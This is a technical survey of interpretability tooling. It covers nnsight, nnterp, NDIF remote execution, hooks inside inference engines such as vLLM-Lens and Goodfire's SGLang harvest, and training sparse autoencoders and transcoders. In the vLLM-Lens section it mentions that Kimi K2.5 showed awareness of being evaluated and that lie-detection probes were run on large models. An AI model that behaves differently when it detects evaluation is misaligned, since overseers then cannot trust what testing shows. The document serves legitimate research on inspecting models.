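In NDIF's *nnsight*, code that requests the output of layer 6 and then the output of layer 0 fails, because the model has already computed layer 0 and will not do so again in that run. In April 2026, the project's README described the result in two ways. The main text warned of a deadlock, in which the thread waits forever, while the troubleshooting table listed an `OutOfOrderError` with the message that a value "was missed".

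This restriction is stricter than the rule against cycles. In the intervention graph, a user could write two independent reads in either order, but with a waiting thread they must be written in the order in which the model runs. For gradients the order is reversed, because the backward pass starts at the output. A user who needs values out of order can call `tracer.invoke()` to open a second block on the same prompts, and that block gets its own thread.

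Patching between two prompts needs one more device:

```python
with model.trace() as tracer:
    barrier = tracer.barrier(2)
    with tracer.invoke("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
        clean = model.transformer.h[5].mlp.output[:, -1]
        barrier()
    with tracer.invoke("The Colosseum is in"):
        barrier()
        model.transformer.h[5].mlp.output[:, -1] = clean
        logits = model.lm_head.output[:, -1].save()
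```

Both prompts go through the model in one batch, so they reach layer 5 together. The barrier holds the second block until the first has stored `clean`. Without the barrier, the second block stops with a `NameError`.

nnsight also reaches values that ordinary PyTorch hooks cannot. Reading a module's `.source` makes the library rewrite that module's forward function and place a hook at every operation inside it. This gives access to attention weights in the middle of an attention block, for example. The operations take their names from Hugging Face's code, such as `attention_interface_0`, so they can change with a new release.

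During text generation, a loop over `tracer.iter[:]` runs once per generated token but doesn't detect when generation has ended, so any code after it in the same block doesn't run. According to the April guide, nnsight issues only a warning. A fixed range, such as `tracer.iter[:5]`, avoids the problem.

Of these libraries, nnsight suits conditional steering best, since the test can be an ordinary `if` between two layers of the same run. It is also the natural choice for developing an experiment on a small model and then repeating it remotely on a large one. It is harder to learn than baukit, because code inside the block looks like ordinary Python but follows additional rules about order and saving.

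### nnterp

nnsight leaves each model's module names unchanged, so a script for GPT-2 fails on Llama. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, adds uniform names on top of nnsight. A table of renaming rules for each architecture turns GPT-2's `transformer.h` and Llama's `model.layers` into `layers`, and both `attn` and `self_attn` into `self_attn`. The original names continue to work. The line `model.layers_output[5]` then returns the stream after layer 5 in any supported model, whether the underlying code returns a tensor or a tuple. nnterp also tests each model as it loads.

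Renaming takes much less work than reimplementation but standardises less. nnterp's uniform names cover the inputs and outputs of layers, attention blocks and MLPs. Dumas left queries, keys, values and the neurons inside MLPs to future work, so individual heads are easier to study in TransformerLens. Dumas lists 26 model classes that work with nnterp, but access to attention weights was unfinished for four of them. Reading attention weights also requires Hugging Face's slower "eager" attention code, because the faster versions don't store them.

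The order rule still applies in nnterp. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*, part of the nnterp documentation, recommends calling `tracer.stop()` after the last value a researcher needs, and gives the usual speed-up as two to five times when only intermediate layers are needed. nnterp is best suited to running one analysis on many model families, such as a logit lens on GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, and includes ready-made functions for the logit lens and steering.

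### Penzai and TDHook

Penzai is for researchers who use JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. JAX is designed for functions without hidden state, which makes hooks awkward. Penzai instead represents the model as a data structure that contains every step of the computation (Johnson, 2024, *Penzai + Treescope*). To change an attention pattern, the user selects the softmax step inside each attention block, inserts a new layer after it, and gets back an edited copy of the model. Users can also make changes that are difficult with hooks, such as replacing an MLP with a linear approximation. Unlike a wrapper, Penzai has its own transformer implementation, into which it loads weights from Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Pythia. According to the forum post *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, the nnsight team considered a similar interface but thought that ordinary PyTorch code inside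 a `with` block would be easier to read and use.

*TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) is designed for models with several inputs and outputs, such as reinforcement learning agents made of separate networks. It stores activations, gradients and results in one common format and includes more than 25 ready-made methods. In Poupart's comparison table, nnsight and pyvene have none, but Poupart chose the table's features to highlight TDHook's strengths.

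### Speed in January 2025

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries on a machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs. The task was activation patching on 32 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The times are in seconds:

| Library | Load GPT-2 XL | Load Gemma 7B | Load Llama 3.1 8B | Patch GPT-2 XL | Patch Gemma 7B | Patch Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
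| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |

On the two larger models, patching took nearly the same time in every library. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that researchers with their own hardware should choose a library by its features and ease of use. The only exception they mention is TransformerLens's slow loading, which they suspect comes from converting the weights. But in their table, TransformerLens also took almost three times as long as the others to patch GPT-2 XL.

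The difference in loading time matters most in short sessions. On Llama, the extra 15 seconds or so is enough time for about 44 patches, while patching all 1,024 heads at this speed would take nearly six minutes in any of the four. The measurements also predate the current software. They were made with a version of nnsight that still built intervention graphs, and with HookedTransformer rather than TransformerBridge, which Larson announced in April 2026 and which loads models differently.

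## Running experiments on very large open models

The timings above cover models of up to 8.5 billion parameters, which fit on one large GPU, but many open-weight models are far bigger. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB, while the four H100s in that test had about 330 GB of memory in total. A researcher can send an experiment to a copy of the model hosted by someone else, and NDIF, the project behind nnsight, offers this service for free. Researchers with enough GPUs can instead run the model themselves in an inference engine and add tools that read its activations.

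### A request to NDIF, step by step

NDIF runs experiments written in nnsight. The Eiffel Tower patch needs only a few changes to run on a remote model:

```python
with model.session(remote=True):
    with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
        clean = model.model.layers[16].mlp.output[:, -1]

    with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
        model.model.layers[16].mlp.output[:, -1] = clean
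        logits = model.lm_head.output[0, -1]
        diff = (logits[paris] - logits[rome]).save()
```

Here `paris` and `rome` are the token IDs of the two answers. The user creates `model` without `dispatch=True`, so nnsight downloads only the model's configuration and builds modules that have shapes but no weights, which a laptop can handle. The session sends both traces as one request, and the server runs them in order, so the second trace can use `clean` from the first without a barrier or a call to `.save()`. The server returns only `diff`, a single number.

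In the system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, nnsight writes the intervention graph as JSON and sends it to NDIF's web server, which queues it for the requested model. A very large model is split across many GPUs, with a separate process holding each slice of the weights. The head process receives the graph and copies it to the others, and they all wait until every process has the full graph. When the experiment needs an activation that is spread over several GPUs, NDIF gathers the pieces into a full tensor, applies the user's operations, and splits the result again so that the model can continue. After the run, the head process puts the saved values in a store and notifies the user's machine, where nnsight downloads them into the user's variables.

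nnsight has since replaced the graph with the user's own code, as described earlier, but requests still go through similar stages. NDIF checks the user's key, queues the request, passes it to the model, runs it, and reports each step. Output from `print` comes back as log messages. A user can also submit a job without waiting and collect the result later. A common mistake is to create a list before the remote block and append to it inside. The server appends to its own copy, and the local list stays empty.

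Sessions can also contain whole training loops. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give code that trains a linear probe on Llama 3.1 405B to predict layer 1's output from layer 0's. The probe, its optimiser and the activations it learns from stay on the server until training ends.

### How users share one model

On an ordinary research cluster, each user reserves machines and loads the model onto them. NDIF's *The Fabric* contrasts this with experiments that use a model already in memory and may last a fraction of a second. But if many people use the same copy, the system must prevent each user from changing it for the others.

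NDIF therefore gives users no direct access to the weights, and its server accepts only operations on a whitelist. Users can still test what a change to the weights would do, because a linear layer with input $x$ and weights $W$ satisfies

$$x(W + \Delta W) = xW + x\,\Delta W$$

Adding $x\,\Delta W$ to a layer's output, where $x$ is the layer's input, has the same effect as adding $\Delta W$ to its weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use this to train a LoRA adapter, a small correction to a model. Their code multiplies an MLP's input by two small matrices and adds the product to the MLP's output. The matrices are part of the user's experiment, so the shared weights never change.

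NDIF's technical documentation for nnsight now includes a whitelist of Python modules for remote runs. This is probably harder to enforce than the whitelist used when experiments were graphs, because a graph contains only named tensor operations, which can be checked against a list, while Python code can do much more.

Users also took turns with the model. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, the server ran a separate forward pass for each request while the others waited in a queue. They simulated between 1 and 100 users, each asking Llama 3.1 8B for the output of one randomly chosen layer on a prompt of up to 24 tokens. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became more variable. These requests were all very short, and one long training session in such a queue could delay many of them. The developers planned to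 combine several users' requests into one batch, which would shorten the wait.

### Which models NDIF hosts

NDIF's home page shows four models: Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J-6B, and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF also offers to deploy other models on demand, including training checkpoints. Its *Get Started* page lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. The selection changes, so users should check `nnsight.ndif_status()` before planning an experiment.

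Another version of NDIF's home page marks Llama 3.1 70B and 8B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm". "Hot" presumably means that the model is already on a GPU and "warm" that it has to be moved there first. NDIF can't keep every model hot on its current hardware, which is one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four smaller A40s each, all in the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, according to NCSA, which runs Delta, so the large node has 1,128 GB. Loading Llama 3.1 405B there at 16 bits per parameter leaves about 300 GB free. That isn't enough for DeepSeek R1, whose 671 billion parameters take up at least 671 GB even at one byte each.

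All the models named here are well behind the best open-weight models of late 2026. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025.

NDIF's pages differ on who may use the service. *Get Started* describes all the models as open for public use, while *The Fabric* says the government-funded hardware is reserved for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A group with neither can still install the software on its own cluster, because NDIF publishes the server code as well as nnsight.

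### Garcon and Petals

Garcon, the internal Anthropic tool that influenced TransformerLens, is an older remote system. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a core part of the company's interpretability infrastructure. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that Garcon users attach hooks to a model on a remote cluster, and that these hooks can run any code. This gives researchers freedom but makes it unsafe to share a model, because one person's code could alter or crash another's experiment. Every user therefore needs a separate copy. A company with many GPUs and a small number of trusted researchers can provide these copies, but a free public service could not do so for a 405-billion-parameter model.

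Petals avoids the safety problem by keeping the researcher's code on their own computer. It is a peer-to-peer network in which each volunteer's machine holds some of a model's layers and passes activations to the next. To patch an activation, the researcher receives the activations at the chosen layer, changes them locally, and sends them back into the network.

Moving activations over a network takes time. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, on a model with a stream 8,192 numbers wide, the stream at one layer comes to

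$$32 \times 20 \times 8{,}192 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 10.5\ \text{MB}$$

At 60 MB a second, downloading the residual stream after one layer takes 0.17 seconds, and sending it back takes the same time. Downloading the stream after every layer of an 80-layer model would take 14 seconds. If the server does the patching and computes the logit difference itself, it has to return only 32 numbers.

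Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the two systems over a network of about this speed, with a private copy of each on a server with one GPU. The systems took about the same time to run the model and return the final layer's activations, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. NDIF is the team's own system, and they note that the makers of Petals designed it mainly for ordinary inference. Still, the result follows from the systems' designs, and the gap should widen with longer prompts and more interventions per run.

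### What remote execution costs

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with nnsight running directly on a machine with four H100s. They timed how long it took to get a model ready and then to patch one batch of 32 prompts. OPT is a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2022. The times are in seconds:

| Model | Load locally | Set up through NDIF | Patch locally | Patch through NDIF |
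|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| OPT 13B | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 | 0.4 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 0.7 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

Local loading time grows almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF's setup time barely changes because the weights are already in memory. Communication adds 0.3 to 0.9 seconds to each patch, an overhead that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe as roughly constant. They conclude that remote execution saves time for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

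However, NDIF saves time only by skipping the loading step. Patching through it was slower at every model size tested. For researchers who already have the hardware, the choice depends on how many runs they plan. By the figures above, running Llama 3.1 8B locally becomes faster overall at the ninth patch, and running the 70B model locally does after about 114. Testing all 1,024 heads of the 8B model takes about 6 minutes locally. Through NDIF, it would take 17 minutes at one request per head, plus any time spent waiting behind other users, though bundling the runs into a session would remove much of that overhead. This comparison matters little to researchers without four H100s, since they have no local option for the larger models.

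### Why simple hooks fail in inference engines

NDIF suits short experiments that return small results. For projects that need activations from thousands of generated answers or billions of tokens of text, the speed of the model code matters more than loading time. Hugging Face's Transformers library is roughly ten times slower than the inference engine vLLM, according to the developers of vLLM-Lens, a tool described below.

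The engines are fast because they use techniques that break the assumptions behind an ordinary hook. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by engineers at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes four of these techniques.

Continuous batching keeps the GPUs busy by joining the tokens of all requests, as they arrive, into one long list. If three users' requests contribute 5, 3 and 1 tokens to a pass, an MLP's output has the shape 9 × width rather than prompts × positions × width. The PyTorch hook from the start of this report selects the last token with `[:, -1]`, but on a flattened batch the same expression selects the last number in every token's vector. A hook that writes there would slightly corrupt all three users' requests, and PyTorch would raise no error as long as the shapes happened to match.

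Chunked prefill splits a long prompt into pieces during prefill, the stage when the model reads the prompt before generating. If the engine works in pieces of 4,096 tokens, a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes three passes. A hook that stores its latest input in a dictionary would keep only the final 1,808 tokens and would number them from zero.

With tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold a slice of every large weight matrix and compute part of the result. A hook in the middle of an MLP can access only the activations on its own GPU. After the GPUs combine their results, each one has the same complete vector. With eight GPUs, a hook that saves this vector on every GPU stores eight copies.

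CUDA graphs record the GPU operations for a pass once and replay them later. This saves the time Python would take to launch each operation, which matters most during generation, when each pass does little work. But a hook is a Python function, so a replay doesn't call it. A hook whose behavior depends on the current activation is particularly hard to fit into a fixed recording.

### vLLM-Lens

vLLM-Lens is a plug-in from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its developers wanted to study behaviour that researchers had found only in very large models. For example, Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, showed awareness of being evaluated, but smaller models tested in the same way did not. The developers found that other tools either didn't support such models, couldn't run across several machines, or were too slow.

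A user adds an option such as `output_residual_stream` or `apply_steering_vectors` to a normal vLLM request. vLLM records where each request's tokens begin in the flattened batch, and the plug-in uses this record to find the right rows. The plug-in can therefore steer one request, run a probe on another and leave a third unchanged in the same pass. With tensor parallelism, it applies steering on every GPU, because all copies of the residual stream must stay the same, but saves activations from only one. It moves the saved activations to main memory, compresses them without loss, and keeps them until the request finishes. vLLM sometimes computes a few tokens beyond the end of an answer, so the plug-in trims the surplus.

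To measure speed, the developers generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B and saved the stream at one layer for every token. They ran the same task with other tools:

| Compared with | vLLM-Lens was faster by |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers with hooks | 8.1 times |
| nnsight 0.6.3 running on vLLM | 10.6 times |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 times |

Plain vLLM, saving nothing, was about 20% faster than vLLM-Lens. Surprisingly, nnsight took longer than the ordinary Transformers library, even though it also ran on vLLM. The developers attributed this mostly to faults that nnsight's team was already fixing. With a preliminary version of the fix, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. nnsight has since reached version 0.8.4, so the 10.6 figure is too old to use for choosing between them.

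The other two figures also need some care, because the developers ran the benchmark on the cluster where they had tuned vLLM-Lens. They used default settings for every library. For libraries that don't set their own batch size, they started at 512 and halved it until the run fitted in memory. The task was to read one layer of the residual stream during generation, which is what vLLM-Lens does best, so the figures are a poor guide to how fast any of these tools would patch attention heads.

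The tests on larger models had no competitor, because nnsight's vLLM version ran out of memory across several machines. The developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 sample conversations. The GPUs were H100s:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
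| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

An experiment on a trillion-parameter model took little more than twice as long as one on Gemma, but used about 18 times as much GPU time (71 GPU-minutes compared with 4). That is practical for a group with access to 16 H100s, but vLLM-Lens doesn't help groups without that hardware.

### Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire needed far more activations to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model. Its engineers wanted residual stream activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. Collecting them would take 347 days at 100 tokens a second, their example of a naive speed.

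They modified the SGLang engine and ran the model only on text they had already collected. This required prefill but not generation, so they could do without CUDA graphs, which help mainly with generation. They saved the residual stream just after each layer adds its MLP output, when the eight GPUs have already combined their results, so they didn't need to gather anything across GPUs.

The remaining problem was to get the data off the GPUs without making the model wait. Kimi K2's stream is 7,168 numbers wide, so at two bytes each and 14,000 tokens a second, one machine produces about 200 MB every second. Goodfire handles this in three stages:

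1. During the forward pass, the modified engine copies the activations to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is very quick, and adds a short note to a queue saying where they are and which tokens they belong to.
2. A separate thread reads the note, waits until the copy is complete, and transfers the data to ordinary memory while the model carries on.
3. Another thread separates the batch into its original documents, works out each token's true position from the chunk it came in, compresses the result and writes it to disk.

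A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second with saving switched on. At that rate, the job would take two and a half days on one machine, and it takes six hours on ten. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would take nearly a week. The compressed files came to about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token, compared with 43 TB uncompressed.

Goodfire trained its autoencoder on these files and then used the features to steer the model's chain of thought as the model generated it. The steering code builds on the same modified engine, but Goodfire doesn't explain how the code works. Few outside groups have made dictionaries for models of this size because doing so takes so much hardware. Even with working software, one layer of one model took 80 GPUs for six hours and 33 TB of disk space.

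### interp-engine

vLLM-Lens and Goodfire's harvest both read the residual stream and nothing else. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, announced a tool with wider access on 31 August. interp-engine runs the experiments on Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore the features and circuits of many models, and is now available as open-source software. It builds on vLLM and offers 34 hook points with the same names in every architecture, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, including architectures that keep several residual streams at once. In its aims it resembles TransformerLens, but it keeps the speed of an inference engine.

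Lin reports that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek V4 Flash. On the same model, interp-engine ran the Jacobian Lens, one of the analysis methods on Neuronpedia, about 7 times faster than Transformers and produced the same output. The gap between the two speedups probably comes from batching. Throughput includes the tokens from all simultaneous requests, and an inference engine gains most when there are many of them. A researcher who studies one prompt at a time can expect a speedup closer to 7 times. Lin also compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models.

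The fastest mode, `vllm-static`, needs more GPU memory than the others. A companion tool called GPU Sizer picks the smallest suitable GPU based on the hook points the user needs.

### What the faster tools leave out

Researchers can train probes and sparse autoencoders, apply the logit lens, and steer a model using only the residual stream. Finding out which attention head moved a piece of information requires more, because the stream holds only the heads' combined output. vLLM-Lens's developers recommend nnsight or TransformerLens for work that needs more than the stream, though they have found that coding agents can add further hooks fairly easily.

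nnsight's vLLM version reaches more values by the same method as NDIF. It gathers the pieces of an activation from all the GPUs, runs the user's code identically on each, and splits the result again. This lets a user treat a distributed activation as if it were on one GPU, but the GPUs have to exchange data at every point the user touches. Goodfire and vLLM-Lens avoid that exchange by reading only where the model has already done it.

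vLLM runs models with PyTorch's gradient tracking switched off, so the quick gradient-based estimates of patching effects described earlier are not available there. NDIF does support gradients, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include code that computes them remotely. NDIF is therefore usually the better choice for tracing a circuit in a very large model, if it hosts the model, while vLLM-Lens or interp-engine is better for running a probe over thousands of generated answers.

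## Training and releasing sparse dictionaries

Researchers often collect activations to train a sparse dictionary. A small dictionary costs less than a dollar to train, but a full set for every layer of several models takes petabytes of storage, so many researchers download a trained dictionary instead. The people who trained it have already chosen the layer, the number of features and the training text.

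### The encoder, the decoder and the sparsity penalty

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) first encodes an activation $x$ as a long list of feature values $f$, most of them zero, and then decodes that list into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ on the use of many features:

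$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The variants differ in $\sigma$ and $S$. The earliest SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and penalised the sum of the feature values (an L1 penalty). TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and needs no penalty. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold $\theta$ to zero, with $\theta$ learned separately for each feature, and penalises the number of nonzero features.

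For example, take the activation $x = (3, 1)$ and four features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Let the encoder use the same directions, with a bias of −2.4 on the third feature and no other biases. The four values before $\sigma$ is applied are 3, 1, 0.2 and −3.

| Variant | Feature values | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3, 1, 0.2, 0 | (3.12, 1.16) | 0.04 |
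| TopK with $k = 2$ | 3, 1, 0, 0 | (3, 1) | 0 |
| JumpReLU with $\theta = 0.5$ | 3, 1, 0, 0 | (3, 1) | 0 |

On a second activation, $(0.2, 2)$, TopK again keeps two features and reconstructs the vector exactly. JumpReLU keeps only the second feature and returns $(0, 2)$, with an error of 0.04. TopK keeps two features even when one would be nearly as accurate, while JumpReLU lets the number vary. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a compromise that fixes the total number of features for a whole batch. With a total of three for these two activations, BatchTopK would keep the values 3, 1 and 2, just as JumpReLU does.

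The L1 penalty makes feature values too small, a side effect called shrinkage. If only one feature is active and its value should be 3, training minimises $(3-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = 3 - \lambda/2$, or 2.8 when $\lambda = 0.4$. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) compared TopK with the L1 version on Llama 3.1 8B. TopK reduced the number of active features from about 150 to 50 and reconstructed the activations at least as well, which they attribute partly to avoiding shrinkage.

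JumpReLU is harder to train because the number of active features changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so the gradient of that number with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) use an approximate gradient inside a narrow band around each threshold. They found that reconstruction gets worse if the band is too wide, and that the thresholds don't train at all if it is too narrow.

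A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It reads the residual stream just before an MLP, after normalisation, and predicts what the MLP will output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

Only skip transcoders have the term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, which captures the linear part of the MLP's behavior and leaves the features to account for the rest. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that transcoders suit circuit analysis because, with attention patterns held fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another in a later layer is linear.

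Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders on the same model and data and found the transcoder features significantly more interpretable. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, researchers could have found some of them by looking at the MLP's neurons.

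In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For a model with 26 layers, the transcoder needs $26 \times 27 / 2 = 351$ blocks of decoder weights instead of 26. This is why few people have trained cross-layer transcoders for large models.

### L0 and loss recovered

L0 is the average number of active features per token. In the example above, JumpReLU used two features and then one, so its L0 is 1.5. A lower L0 gives a shorter description of each activation but usually a worse reconstruction.

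The squared error doesn't show whether the missing part mattered to the model. Researchers therefore put $\hat{x}$ back in place of $x$ during a run and measure the language model's loss, which is higher the less probability the model gives to the actual next token. The share of loss recovered compares this with a run in which zeros replace the activation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

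Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model's loss is 2.5 normally, 2.7 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and 10.5 when zeros replace them. The SAE then recovers $7.8/8.0 = 97.5\%$ of the loss. Another SAE, for the output of a single MLP, also raises the loss from 2.5 to 2.7, but zeroing that output raises it only to 2.9. This SAE recovers 50%, even though both SAEs raise the loss by 0.2. Percentages from different places in a model are therefore not comparable.

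Lieberum and colleagues instead report the increase in loss itself, which is 0.2 in both cases, and call it delta loss. They found larger increases for dictionaries of the residual stream than for those of MLP or attention outputs. The stream carries everything the earlier layers have produced, so even a small error there can raise the loss a lot.

Measures of reconstruction error also vary between releases. Lieberum and colleagues divide the squared error by the activation's squared distance from the average activation, while He and colleagues divide it by the activation's squared length. If the average accounts for half of the squared length, an error of 20% by the first measure is 10% by the second.

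### From text to a saved dictionary

Training an SAE takes a language model, a large amount of text and a place in the model to read activations from. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* gives a small example that trains 16,384 features on the MLP output of a one-layer model trained on children's stories. The library streams the text from Hugging Face, so training can start before the download finishes, and cuts it into pieces of 256 tokens. It runs the model on these pieces and collects the activations at a TransformerLens hook point. The SAE trains for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, or about 123 million activations in total.

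The guide recommends turning off TransformerLens's default centring of what components write to the stream, so that the SAE fits the unprocessed model.

Activations from the same document resemble each other, so the libraries mix activations from many documents in a buffer and draw training batches from it at random. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but did not test this.

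Activations also differ in size by several orders of magnitude between layers, so a penalty strength $\lambda$ that works at one layer would fail at another. Trainers therefore divide all activations from each place in the model by a constant $s$. After training, they multiply the biases and thresholds by $s$ so that the dictionary accepts raw activations. If they skip that step and $s$ is large, the thresholds will be far too low and many features will be active when they should not be.

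A few activations, often those of a text's first token, are so large that they would dominate the squared error. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes removing these activations based on their size. The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope teams leave out special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text.

Some features end up inactive on every input. These dead features receive no gradient from the reconstruction error, so ordinary training can't revive them. The Qwen team added a second loss term, with a weight of 1/32, to reduce the number of dead features. Terms of this kind train the dead features to predict the error left by the active ones. The team reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all its dictionaries. He and colleagues didn't use such a term. Instead, they allowed 4,096 active features at the start of training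 and reduced the number to the target over the first tenth of the steps.

Features that are active too often are also a problem, because they tend to be harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequent features and report that an aggressive version eliminated features active on more than 10% of tokens.

Finally, the library saves the weights in a form that others can load. BatchTopK needs a batch of inputs to decide which features to keep, so SAELens saves such dictionaries as JumpReLU, with fixed thresholds. It also saves the training settings, which other people can copy for their own runs. Loading a released dictionary takes only a few lines:

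```python
from sae_lens import SAE

sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gemma-scope-2-1b-pt-res-all",
    sae_id="layer_12_width_16k_l0_small",
)
features = sae.encode(activations)
```

The names record most of the choices the user has accepted: the pretrained 1B model, the residual stream, layer 12, about 16,000 features and a low L0.

### Four training libraries

SAELens is one of several libraries for training sparse dictionaries. Samuel Marks and others wrote dictionary_learning, which uses nnsight. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains sparsify. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai made Llama Scope and maintains Llamascopium, a library formerly called Language-Model-SAEs.

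| Library | Reads the model through | Handling of activations | Types of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAELens | TransformerLens or Hugging Face | Computes them during training, or saves them to disk first | L1, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, matching pursuit |
| dictionary_learning | nnsight | Keeps a buffer and refills it when half empty | Eight types, including TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka |
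| sparsify | Hugging Face | Always computes them during training | TopK SAEs and transcoders |
| Llamascopium | TransformerLens | Fills a buffer from text; has a separate tool for generating them | SAEs, cross-layer transcoders, crosscoders, attention dictionaries and others |

EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* presents the library's main difference from SAELens as computing activations during training instead of storing them on disk. SAELens saves activations only if the user asks, so the difference is smaller than this suggests. Recomputing activations avoids using disk space but requires running the language model again for each new training setting. The sparsify library can also place the dictionaries for different layers on different GPUs. In one of EleutherAI's examples, it trains an SAE for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs, using no more than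 48 GB of memory on each.

sparsify was built around TopK because EleutherAI considers it better than an L1 penalty. SAELens now labels both "legacy" and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU. It warns that JumpReLU with Google DeepMind's original loss works best with 2 billion training tokens or more, so BatchTopK is the easier choice for a small run.

dictionary_learning works with any Hugging Face model, according to the copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms. Karvonen, who helps develop it, recommends it in *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* to people who want to invent new types of SAE, because adding one takes a single file of about 350 lines. It doesn't support multiple GPUs. He estimates that training six SAEs of 16,000 features each on Gemma 2 2B, with 200 million tokens per SAE, takes six hours on a consumer graphics card, or about $1.20.

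OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* supports the widest range of dictionaries and can split both training and analysis across many machines. It can convert its ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs to the SAELens format. Its analysis tools require a separate database, which is a lot to set up for a single experiment.

Researchers still often do small custom training runs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports training SAEs in SAELens on 50 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B. Google DeepMind used 80 times as many tokens for the smallest dictionaries it released for the same model.

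### How much storage one model needs

Google DeepMind's larger runs show why storage becomes a problem. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B is 3,584 numbers wide. Lieberum and colleagues trained many of their dictionaries on 8 billion tokens and stored each number in four bytes, so the activations from one place in the model take up

$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 3{,}584 \times 4\ \text{bytes} \approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

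The model has 42 layers, and they trained dictionaries at three places in each. Storing the activations from all 126 places takes about 14 petabytes (PB, thousands of terabytes). Adding the activations of Gemma 2 2B brings their estimate to about 19 PB. A finished dictionary with 131,072 features contains about 940 million numbers, or 3.8 GB, roughly one thirty-thousandth the size of the activations used to train it.

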